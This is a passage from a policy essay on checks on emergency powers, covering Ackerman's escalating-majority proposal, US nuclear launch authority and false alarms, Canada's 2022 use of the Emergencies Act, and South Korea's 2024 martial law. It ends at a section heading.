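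After-the-fact review worked in one respect, since Trump issued an order ending the tariffs on the day of the ruling. But the ruling came more than a year after the first tariff declarations. A late ruling can still do some good in a tariff case because money can be paid back, but it could do much less about an irreversible measure.

### Bills that would end an emergency by default

The most prominent reform bill is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. Under its main rule, as Protect Democracy describes it, an emergency declaration would lapse after 30 days unless a majority in each chamber voted to continue it. The president would then need new approval every year. Special procedures would prevent a filibuster, which normally means a Senate bill needs 60 votes.

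*Chadha* is no obstacle to this rule, because Congress would be passing a resolution to continue the emergency, and a president who wanted it to continue would sign. The rule would also have settled the 2019 dispute, since both chambers had voted against the emergency by 17 March, thirty days after the declaration. Trump would have needed a majority in each chamber to continue it, rather than the third of one chamber that was enough to sustain his veto.

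The bill closely resembles the 30-day proposal that Congress rejected in the 1970s. A Senate committee approved a version in 2019, but it never reached a floor vote, and no version had become law by June 2026, when Trump was still renewing emergencies by notice. A president has little reason to sign a bill that weakens his own office, so reformers may need two-thirds majorities to override a veto, which they can't muster even to end a single emergency. Earlier versions exempted emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone, which would have left most existing emergencies untouched.

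### Ackerman's escalating majority

A president whose party controlled both chambers could still renew an emergency indefinitely under the ARTICLE ONE Act. Ackerman wanted to prevent such indefinite renewal. Writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he feared a cycle in which each new attack brought repressive laws that outlasted the panic. He would let the government detain suspects for a few weeks without the usual evidence, in exchange for strict rules for returning to normal law.

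Ackerman would allow a declaration of emergency only after an actual attack. He argues that security services always report serious threats and that outsiders can't check a secret warning. The president could then act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for two at most if it was not. After that, a simple majority could continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. A president who lost a vote couldn't start again with a simple majority, because the threshold would come down only as gradually as it had gone up.

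Ackerman expects few legislators to vote no in the week after an attack. But a legislator who has already voted yes twice can vote no the third time without looking weak. The president knows he will soon need the opposition's votes, so he has a reason to use his powers carefully from the start.

South Africa's constitution contains a simple version of the escalating majority, in which later extensions of an emergency need 60% of the National Assembly. Ackerman welcomes it but thinks the required majority should rise higher. After the 1999 election the African National Congress held 266 of 400 seats, enough to reach 60% without any opposition votes.

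Legislators can't judge an emergency if the executive controls all the information about it. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and give the committees immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the governing party would choose the one it disliked least. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that did not hold the presidency, even if it controlled Congress. The committees would report before each renewal vote, in secret session if necessary, and the opposition would control an inquest after the emergency.

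Ackerman also wants the government to pay every innocent person it detains, partly as a matter of justice, and to take the money from the security services' own budget. In 1988 Congress awarded $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American whom the government had interned during the Second World War. Ackerman calculates that this was worth $3.36 a day in 1945 money for someone held for two years. Payment would also give officials a reason to find and release people they had detained by mistake.

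Judges would mostly stay out of the decision to declare an emergency and would mainly enforce the vote. If the president needed 80 votes in the Senate, got 75 and continued the emergency anyway, a court could declare it over without assessing secret evidence. Making violations this clear is one of the plan's best features, but it helps only if officials obey the court.

The detention power drew the sharpest criticism. In *The Priority of Morality*, Cole (2004) objected that detaining people without individual suspicion is wrong in itself, and that reassuring the public does not excuse it. His objection applies to the power Ackerman would give the executive. The voting schedule doesn't depend on that power, and a legislature could attach it to quite different ones.

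### The Covid-19 emergency on Ackerman's schedule

Ackerman designed his schedule for terrorism, but the Covid-19 emergency is a useful test case because it lasted more than three years. Trump declared it on 13 March 2020, while Congress was in session, so under Ackerman's schedule he could have acted without congressional approval for one week. With two-month extensions, Congress would have voted on the following schedule.

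| Vote due by | Share needed to continue | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2020 | Simple majority | 51 |
| 20 May 2020 | 60% | 41 |
| 20 July 2020 | 70% | 31 |
| 20 September 2020, then every two months | 80% | 21 |

Under Ackerman's proposal, keeping the emergency in force until April 2023 would have taken 19 successful votes in each chamber, 16 of them requiring 80% majorities. It would almost certainly have ended much sooner. The Senate voted to end it by 48–47 in March 2022 and by 62–36 in November, though neither resolution became law. The 47 senators who voted against ending it in March were far short of the 80 needed to extend it under Ackerman's proposal.

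Ending the emergency earlier would have prevented at least one questionable use of it. Biden relied on it when he tried to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars in student debt. Protect Democracy counts this attempt as an abuse, and the Supreme Court blocked it in 2023.

But roughly four-fifths of American deaths from Covid-19 came after the threshold reached its maximum, when 21 senators could have ended the emergency. About 200,000 Americans had died by that date, 20 September 2020, and about 1.1 million had died by April 2023. Ending the emergency would probably have done only modest harm, because the health secretary had declared a separate public health emergency under another law, and state governors had ordered most of the lockdowns. With a deadlier pathogen, the president might depend much more on the powers that 21 senators could take away.

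### When the danger does not fade

The escalating majority works best when the danger declines along with the panic. Suppose an engineered pathogen keeps causing outbreaks, and that each two-month renewal needs an 80% majority and has a 90% chance of passing. If the votes are independent, the chance of winning the twelve in a row needed for two years is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%. A minority might sincerely oppose renewal, or it could demand unrelated concessions every two months in return for its support.

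Ackerman did not claim that his schedule suited such cases. He wrote that unlimited powers "may well be a plausible response when confronting an existential threat", by which he meant a threat to the survival of the state, not of humanity. He wanted constitutions to set different rules for different kinds of emergency, and praised Canada for requiring a renewal vote every 30 days in a public order emergency but only every 120 days in a war.

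The most convincing reply to the problem of a lasting danger is that Congress should deal with it by ordinary law. Ackerman's schedule allows about six months before the first 80% vote, and Congress can legislate faster than that. The Senate passed its main Covid-19 relief bill by 96–0 within two weeks of the declaration. An ordinary law could keep laboratories closed or require tests at airports without leaving the president general emergency powers. A minority of senators could still usually block such a law by filibuster, but that takes 41 senators, about twice the 21 needed to defeat an 80% vote.

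A legislature could also make the schedule gentler. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to its details, and in his longer essay he accepts slower steps or a final threshold below 80%. Varying the threshold with the power might be better still, because the danger of entrenchment is much greater when the executive can lock up its opponents. Detaining people on suspicion could require 80% approval after six months, while keeping a dangerous laboratory shut could require only a simple majority.

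The opposition-led committees would also help, because sceptics are more likely to believe in a hidden danger if their own colleagues have read the secret evidence and say it is sound. If those colleagues remain unconvinced after six months, the alarm may well be false, although a very partisan opposition might reject any evidence.

As a last resort, a simple majority in Congress could repeal the rules themselves, because Ackerman proposed an ordinary statute rather than a constitutional amendment, which he thought hopeless in the United States. He hoped that legislators would hesitate to destroy a law they had passed in calmer times. The possibility of repeal makes the plan less likely to end powers still needed in a real catastrophe, but also less able to stop a majority that merely wants to keep them.

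Ackerman's trigger, an actual attack, is harder to adapt. It is difficult to fake, but for some existential threats it would come too late. A legislature could allow a declaration before any harm occurred and compensate by requiring a larger majority at the first vote. The president would still act alone for the week before that vote, which is far longer than it takes to launch nuclear weapons.

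## Nuclear launch authority: decisions in minutes

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike at any moment, without declaring an emergency or getting anyone's agreement. This power, which officials call sole authority, is the best-documented standing emergency power over a decision that could end a civilisation. The law sets no trigger for its use and no expiry date, and any review would come after the missiles had landed and might never happen.

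The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch rests largely on policy and tradition, which lawyers defend by citing the president's role as commander in chief. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the first written form of this authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the use of atomic weapons to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

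### From the first warning to the launch

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out a minute-by-minute timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
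| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect his advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order to the crews |
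| 20–22 | The crews check the codes, then aim and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On this timetable the president has about seven minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reports estimates of less than ten minutes, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates two or three at best. Nobody has timed the procedure in a real attack. Each extra minute the warning teams take to check their data leaves the president one minute less.

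Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about fifteen minutes. By Blair's figures, the president's briefing ends at minute ten and the first American missile leaves about five minutes after his order, so he has no time to decide if he wants to launch before the incoming missiles arrive.

The president may get little help from advisers. Blair notes that some fail to join the call in time, even in exercises, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The defence secretary does not have to confirm the order, contrary to what many people believe (Arms Control Today, 2018).

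### What planners settle in advance

Most of the planning takes place years before any alarm. The president issues general guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve, military planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting short list of options is kept in a briefcase, the "football", which an officer carries near the president at all times. The list used to be longer, but Jimmy Carter complained that it was too complicated to use quickly. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the newer version to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain.

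The president may ask for a strike that is not among the prepared options, although planners could put together only a small one in the time available. He proves his identity with a code printed on a card, but this check does not establish that he is sober or well informed.

The missile crews also have little chance to stop a bad order. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and any two crews can launch all 50, so the missiles could still be launched if six of the ten officers refused. The crews are underground and cannot know why the order was given, so the only people well placed to object are senior officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Command, who must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine them complying with one, though he acknowledged this was theoretically possible.

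The president still has to decide whether to believe the warning, whether to respond before the warheads land, and how many people to kill.

Britain also gives this decision to one person, the prime minister, but it has removed most of the time pressure. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines. At least one submarine is always at sea, and the government says the submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters that tell the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly each have a briefcase for sending launch orders. Outside experts are unsure whether the president can order a launch without the other two.

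### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American missile warning centre showed a full-scale Soviet attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright (2015)) explains that operators could not dismiss it as a local glitch, because the same warning had appeared at other command posts. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball (2019)). The attack was a test scenario that someone had loaded into the live warning system. It took about six minutes to establish this by contacting the satellite and radar stations directly, none of which had detected a missile.

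The second case began at about 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. A computer chip had failed and put random digits into messages between command posts. Officers became suspicious within minutes because the numbers kept changing and the sensors showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews started their engines, but that this time the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference.

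Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president during one of these alarms when he learned that it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June is more likely, since the November alarm came mid-morning.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not yet be sure the alarm was false, but he told his superiors it was. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars would have picked up real missiles within about 15 minutes, but they detected none. Investigators later concluded that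 the system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

In each case, a second source of evidence without the same fault settled the matter. For this reason, the American system now compares data from infrared satellites and ground radar. But the radars contribute only from about minute ten, so a president who decided right after the briefing might have only satellite data.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a 2019 study ordered by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues point out that no false warning has ever reached the stage of a presidential decision. They consider a massive launch against an imaginary attack extremely unlikely, partly because officers would ask whether an attack made sense in the circumstances. That is reassuring in peacetime, when real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false, but much less so during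 a war with Russia, when an attack would make sense. They too consider a mistake during a conflict the greater risk.

### The case for leaving it to one person

Sole authority began as a restraint on the military. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved an order for the air force to use the atomic bomb on Japan and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman took control in August, after the first two had been dropped. Later presidents let some commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a fresh order, and the last such formal arrangement seems to have ended in 1992. According to Kehler, it ended because the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. If the president could not act in time, the power might well go to several generals instead of to Congress.

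The other main argument is deterrence. An enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought it could destroy America's land-based missiles while American leaders were still debating. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia is less likely to attack if it knows the president could launch hundreds of weapons within minutes.

Both arguments depend on the president being sane, which officials have sometimes doubted. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state if Richard Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, similarly asked officers to call him in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man could have legally overruled the president, so these checks would have worked only if officers were willing to delay a possibly lawful order.

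A president who asked to start a nuclear war without provocation would probably face many questions. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when almost any strike is easier to justify. He told Knight-Boyle that killing 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful and proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans. The president would have to convince only his own officers and their lawyers that the strike would save those lives.

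### Why reformers concentrate on first use

A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has time to consult someone, but he may not if the country is under nuclear attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that even those who question sole authority accept this. Most proposals therefore restrict first use but not retaliation.

The most restrictive of the main bills, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike (PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview*). Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced it in January 2025. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first confirmed an enemy nuclear strike to the president. Blair called the idea a good step in Princeton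 Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, but warned that a president might still make a terrible decision years into a war. The bill would raise a constitutional dispute over how far Congress may direct a commander in chief in wartime.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would keep the decision within the executive. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy, and neither certificate would be needed under enemy attack. The proposal would limit the president's power, because officers could refuse to launch without committing mutiny if a certificate was missing. It would also protect that power, because officers would have less reason to doubt an order that two senior officials had certified.

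Knight-Boyle objects that people could argue over what counts as an enemy attack, and that two unelected officials would gain a veto over an elected president. The first objection applies to almost any trigger, though it matters more when there is little time to argue. The second is weaker, since the president chose both officials and can dismiss them. The greater danger is that he would choose people who never say no. Even so, dismissing a defence secretary to start a nuclear war would at least alert everyone else.

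No such bill has become law. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that few members of Congress have signed on, and thinks the bills are unlikely to advance.

Neither proposal would do much about false alarms. A president who launches in response to one starts a nuclear war, but everyone involved believes he is retaliating, so the rules for retaliation apply.

### Forces that can wait

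The best protection against a false alarm is being able to delay the decision until after the warheads are due. By minute 30, it will be clear whether the attack is real. A country can wait that long if enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and American submarines on patrol almost certainly would. Most of the pressure to decide quickly comes from the land-based missiles, because they can't be moved out of the way.

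William Perry, a former defence secretary, and his co-author Tom Collina would take these missiles off alert and end the option of launching on warning. Weaver objects to taking them off alert because the guidance systems often fail when technicians switch them back on, and because Russia and the United States might race to get their missiles ready first in a crisis. The risk of a race is serious, but a rule against launching on warning would avoid both problems, because the missiles could stay on alert, ready to be fired after an attack.

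Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the option of a quick launch because having it makes an attacker's plans less certain. But they also conclude that Russia almost certainly could not destroy a large part of the American force, because it can't find the submarines. If so, the option probably adds little deterrence. Chambers and colleagues would rather make the weapons and communications harder to destroy, so that a president feels less pressure to launch quickly.

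Waiting is also risky because the first warheads might kill the president or cut him off from the submarines. The warning and communications network therefore has to survive too. By some estimates it contains about 250 systems, many of which the Pentagon is replacing (Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026)). Dumbacher describes a compromise in which the president would decide during the attack but order the military to act at a set later hour. This would leave time to cancel the order if no warheads arrived, though she expects the military to resist this approach because of its effect on deterrence.

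### Can a country deliberate in advance?

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people can act fast without giving up thinking if they do the thinking beforehand and practise until the right action becomes a habit. Someone trained in CPR, for example, doesn't have to work out the steps beside the patient. Switzerland deliberated about nuclear war in advance and built shelters for its whole population. Scarry regards the constitutional rule that Congress declares war as another way of making a country deliberate before it acts, and believes that nuclear weapons have destroyed that rule.

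By her standard, the American system has prepared the wrong people. Launch crews train constantly, but the public and Congress have no part in the decision to launch, and the president may have had little practice. Chambers and colleagues recommend yearly exercises for the president's senior advisers, with a stand-in playing the president if necessary. They admit that officials are often too busy to attend and may fear embarrassing leaks if they perform badly.

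The most serious objection to Scarry is that practice works when people already know the right response. Cardiac arrests are much alike, but nobody has faced a nuclear attack by a major power, so a drill for one may teach the wrong habit. Practice also causes accidents. The 1979 alarm came from a test scenario, and Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

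This objection is right about choosing whom to kill after a real attack, which nobody can settle sensibly in advance. It is weaker against a general rule, such as never launching on warning alone. Congress could debate that rule for a year, and the president could rehearse following it. Kehler also ran exercises on situations that none of his plans covered, to get his staff used to surprises. Scarry goes further and wants to eliminate nuclear weapons, because she believes no democracy can properly control them.

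### Keeping a human in control

The United States has promised not to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, and in October 2025 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Congress has enacted the same language, according to the reference article *Nuclear command and control*.

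The effect of the agreement with China is harder to judge. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps to follow up on it. That month, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 agreement, thinks the main danger from AI in this field is that it could feed false information into intelligence or command systems. A human would still decide whether to launch, but would have perhaps seven minutes to notice the mistake.

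## Canada in 2022 and South Korea in 2024: two tests of outside review

Most emergencies, unlike a nuclear attack, leave time for a parliament or a court to review the executive's decision before it is too late to affect the outcome. For nine days in February 2022, Canada used its emergency law against truck blockades, and its courts are still deciding whether that was lawful. South Korea's president declared martial law late one evening in December 2024, and parliament voted it down in under three hours.

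Canada's reviewers had plenty of time and disagreed with each other. The South Korean legislators who voted were unanimous, but they could meet only because some of them climbed fences, citizens crowded the gates, and some soldiers did not fully carry out their orders.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's War Measures Act let the cabinet rule by decree once it had declared that a war or an insurrection existed. Pierre Trudeau's government used it in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police arrested nearly 500 people without warrants and never charged most of them. In 1988 Parliament replaced the act with a law that is much harder to invoke.

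The new law, the *Emergencies Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1988), defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must also either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province can't handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territory.

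The Act has four kinds of emergency, each with its own powers and expiry date. A public welfare emergency, which covers disease, natural disasters and accidents, lasts 90 days unless the cabinet extends it. The cabinet can declare one when the danger is still imminent, so it would not have to wait for an engineered virus to reach Canada.

A public order emergency lasts 30 days and must also arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase taken from the law on CSIS, the country's intelligence service. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Emergencies Act* (2022) explains that these threats include espionage, foreign interference that threatens people, violence for political ends and attempts to overthrow the government.

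A declaration takes effect at once. Within seven sitting days, the cabinet must give both houses of Parliament its reasons and ask them to confirm the declaration. If either house votes no, the emergency ends that day. Even after a yes vote, 20 members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force another vote on ending it, with debate limited to ten hours. This legislative veto is much stronger than the American one because one chamber is enough and the executive can't veto the result.

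According to the Department of Justice Canada, the cabinet must start an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the report must reach Parliament within 360 days. But the cabinet writes the inquiry's terms and chooses who leads it.

### Nine days in February 2022

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles to Ottawa to oppose Covid-19 restrictions. Large trucks blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks, and other vehicles blocked border crossings, including those at Windsor, Ontario, and Coutts, Alberta. Police reopened the Windsor bridge on 13 February, using an ordinary court order. Early the next morning, they seized guns at Coutts.

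On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's cabinet declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Act in its 34 years. Rules issued the next day banned gatherings likely to breach the peace at Parliament, border crossings and other protected places. They also let the government order tow-truck companies to remove vehicles, since many of them had refused. The measures also banned support for people taking part, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026).

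The government put its motion before the Commons on 16 February, and debate began the next day. The Commons cancelled its sitting on 18 February because police had started clearing the protesters outside. By 20 February they had cleared the centre of Ottawa. The Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151, and the Senate began its debate the next day. Trudeau revoked the declaration on 23 February, so the Senate never voted.

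The most unusual measure was an order requiring banks to stop serving anyone directly or indirectly involved in the banned protests. Police supplied names, and the banks decided what to freeze, without a judge's warrant. A finance official told members of Parliament on 22 February that banks had frozen about C$7.8 million in just over 200 accounts, according to American Banker's *Banks freeze millions in convoy funds under Trudeau edict*. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) reports 246 accounts and other financial products by 23 February. Finance department testimony on openparliament.ca puts the total at about 280 products and C$8 million, nearly half of it from one payment company.

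The *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) from the RCMP, Canada's national police, says that the force's list named influential protesters and the owners or drivers of vehicles that stayed, and never included donors. Eyre, who writes for a group that challenged the government in court, says in *Trudeau's ultimate overreach* that a list of convoy sympathisers reached thousands of brokerages and other firms, with no official account of what happened to the people on it. The figures suggest a narrow use of a very broad power, but they count only what banks reported.

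Parliament's vote was a weaker check than it looks, because Trudeau led a minority government and hinted that losing the vote would bring it down. One member of his party told the Commons that he doubted the powers were still needed, but that he would vote for them because he did not want an election. The Reichstag's Social Democrats had tolerated Brüning's decrees for a similar reason, though they had far more to fear.

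### Why the inquiry and the courts disagreed

The Public Order Emergency Commission (2023), led by the judge Paul Rouleau, examined more than 85,000 documents and heard 76 witnesses, including Trudeau. Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe there was a national emergency arising from threats to Canada's security. According to CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds*, he reached this conclusion "with reluctance". He wrote that the factual basis was not overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree.

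In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, ruled the declaration unreasonable. Two years later, in *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. It found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat to national security or a national emergency. It also found that the ban on gatherings violated freedom of expression, because it criminalized even peaceful protesters, and that the order to banks allowed unreasonable searches.

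The disagreement was mostly over what counts as a threat. In this case the Act required a threat of serious violence for a political purpose, and CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet this definition. Rouleau thought ministers could use a wider range of information than CSIS did, and could reasonably fear violence after police found the guns at Coutts. The judges read the definition more strictly. In their view, the economic damage from a blocked bridge was not serious violence, and police had dealt with Coutts under ordinary criminal law.

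Rouleau and the judges also differed on whether other laws were enough. Rouleau accepted that ministers could doubt this after three weeks of failure in Ottawa, while the judges found that the government had not proved those laws inadequate. Hours before the declaration, the head of the RCMP had written that police had not yet used all their existing tools. She told the inquiry that she had not said so at the ministers' meeting the evening before. An outside reviewer may therefore learn something important that the people who declared the emergency never heard.

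Rouleau and the judges differed partly because they had different roles. Rouleau's finding is not binding, and the article *Rouleau's Overreach* disputes whether his mandate let him decide if the threshold was met. A court ruling limits every later government, so judges have more reason to worry about what a loose reading of the threshold would allow next time.

The government's lawyers argued that Mosley had relied on hindsight, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. Mosley had helped their case by admitting that he might have agreed to use the Act if he had been in the ministers' place, but his point was that a sensible person under pressure can still exceed the law. The Court of Appeal based its conclusion on the record that ministers had at the time, which is a good answer to the lawyers' argument.

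On the law as written, the courts have the better argument, since Parliament chose narrow terms to prevent another October 1970. Whether those terms are wise is a separate question, and Rouleau recommended that Parliament replace the definition borrowed from the CSIS Act with one written for emergencies. A legislature can debate that change better in a calm year than during a blockade.

The Supreme Court of Canada will make the final ruling. On 22 October 2026, it agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two of the groups that had sued, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*.

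### What a ruling can do four years later

The appeal ruling came almost four years after the powers ended, and it could not undo the days people had spent without access to their bank accounts. Eyre concedes that none of the ministers will go to jail or face other sanctions, and hopes only that politicians will think twice next time.

Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that courts in Britain, Canada and similar legal systems have usually deferred to governments that declare emergencies. The Canadian ruling is an exception. Howard Sapers, whose civil liberties association won the case, told meadowlakeNOW that the ruling offers "some guardrails", though a government could still try to abuse the Emergencies Act. The ruling also gives the next cabinet that considers using the Act a practical reason to write down its evidence for each part of the legal test before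 it declares an emergency.

The inquiry was much faster. It reported within a year and made the prime minister answer questions in public. It may also have influenced ministers before it began, because they knew when they declared the emergency that an inquiry would follow. They ended the emergency after nine of the 30 days allowed, but the streets were clear by then, so we cannot tell whether the prospect of an inquiry affected their decision.

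### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution also lets the executive act without prior approval. Under Article 77, the president may declare martial law in a war, an armed conflict or a similar national emergency if he needs troops for military reasons or to keep order. He must notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all its members demand an end to martial law, he must comply. The article contains no sunset clause.

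By 3 December 2024, the opposition-controlled Assembly had cut President Yoon Suk Yeol's budget and impeached several of his officials. There was no war. These were the main events of that night, with approximate times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law on television, promising to root out "anti-state forces" |
| 10:50 pm | Police begin to block the gates of the National Assembly |
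| 11:00 pm | A military decree takes effect that bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:05 pm | Police let members and staff in for about half an hour, then close the gates again |
| 11:50 pm | Helicopters carrying special forces start landing behind the Assembly |
| 12:35 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 12:50 am | Speaker Woo Won-shik opens the session |
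| 1:01 am | Members vote 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| 4:27 am | Yoon announces that he will lift it |
| 4:30 am | The cabinet approves |

The decree also put the media under military control, banned strikes and ordered striking doctors back to work within 48 hours. Its ban on the Assembly's work was plainly unlawful. Article 77 lets martial law restrict the press, public gatherings and the powers of the government and the courts, but it does not mention the legislature.

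Woo had climbed a fence to get in. Once the session began, members shouted at him to hold the vote, but he waited until staff had formally registered the motion, so that nobody could challenge the result later. Eighteen of the 190 members who voted belonged to Yoon's party.

The constitution requires the president to comply but sets no deadline. Yoon took almost three and a half hours. Prosecutors say that during that time he told a commander that he could declare martial law a second or third time, which Yoon denies. A legislative veto with no deadline gives a president time to look for a way around it.

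### What the constitution could not supply

The motion needed 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly and received 190. If soldiers had removed 40 of the members in the chamber, or police had kept them outside, the motion would have failed and the president would have had no legal duty to lift martial law.

Thousands of citizens came to the Assembly within an hour or two. Some helped members over the fence, and others stood in front of military vehicles. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. This delayed the soldiers by minutes, and members voted less than half an hour after the soldiers broke in.

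Several officers later testified that they had also slowed the operation. The colonel responsible for military flights over central Seoul three times refused to let the helicopters in because nobody would tell him what they were for. His refusals delayed them by about 40 minutes while members were still trying to get inside. Another colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the door and bring out the people inside, and that he did not do so. Yoon disputes this account.

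Such testimony deserves a little suspicion, because officers gave it after martial law had failed, when they had good reason to look reluctant. But what happened that night supports it fairly well. The soldiers were armed and trained to storm buildings, yet they fired no shots and dragged nobody out of the chamber. The Constitutional Court believed Kwak and attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

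The soldiers had several reasons to hold back. Many had not learned where they were going until they arrived, and some had expected a mission against North Korea. Cameras were broadcasting their actions. They also knew what had happened in Gwangju in May 1980, when citizens rose against the military dictator Chun Doo-hwan and soldiers killed hundreds of them, possibly thousands. A court later convicted Chun and other officers, so the soldiers in Seoul could guess that they might be convicted too if the coup failed.

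The soldiers' restraint was probably decisive, but it's weak evidence that soldiers would refuse orders in other crises. Many people obeyed that night. The helicopters eventually flew, police closed the gates, and soldiers broke the windows. Anyone in Seoul could also see that there was no war. If the president had pointed to a real attack or a deadly epidemic, an order to clear the building would have sounded much less absurd.

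### Yoon's removal and trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, after members of his party blocked a first attempt by boycotting the vote. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously on 4 April 2025, four months after the declaration. It found that martial law had no legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedure.

One required step was a cabinet discussion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he went on television. Several testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views. He notified nine others too late or not at all. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide this and later destroyed the document.

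Yoon received a seven-year sentence for those offences and for using his security service to resist arrest. The Supreme Court made the sentence final on 9 July 2026, 583 days after the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. In February 2026 a lower court had sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon maintains that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection and that he meant it as a warning to the opposition.

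In a third case, the most important for anyone who designs triggers, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had sent south. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and an appeal court cut this to 23 on 4 December 2026, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports. Even Ackerman's strict trigger, an actual attack, might not stop a president who commands an army, because he may be able to provoke an attack.

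### Changing the martial-law rules

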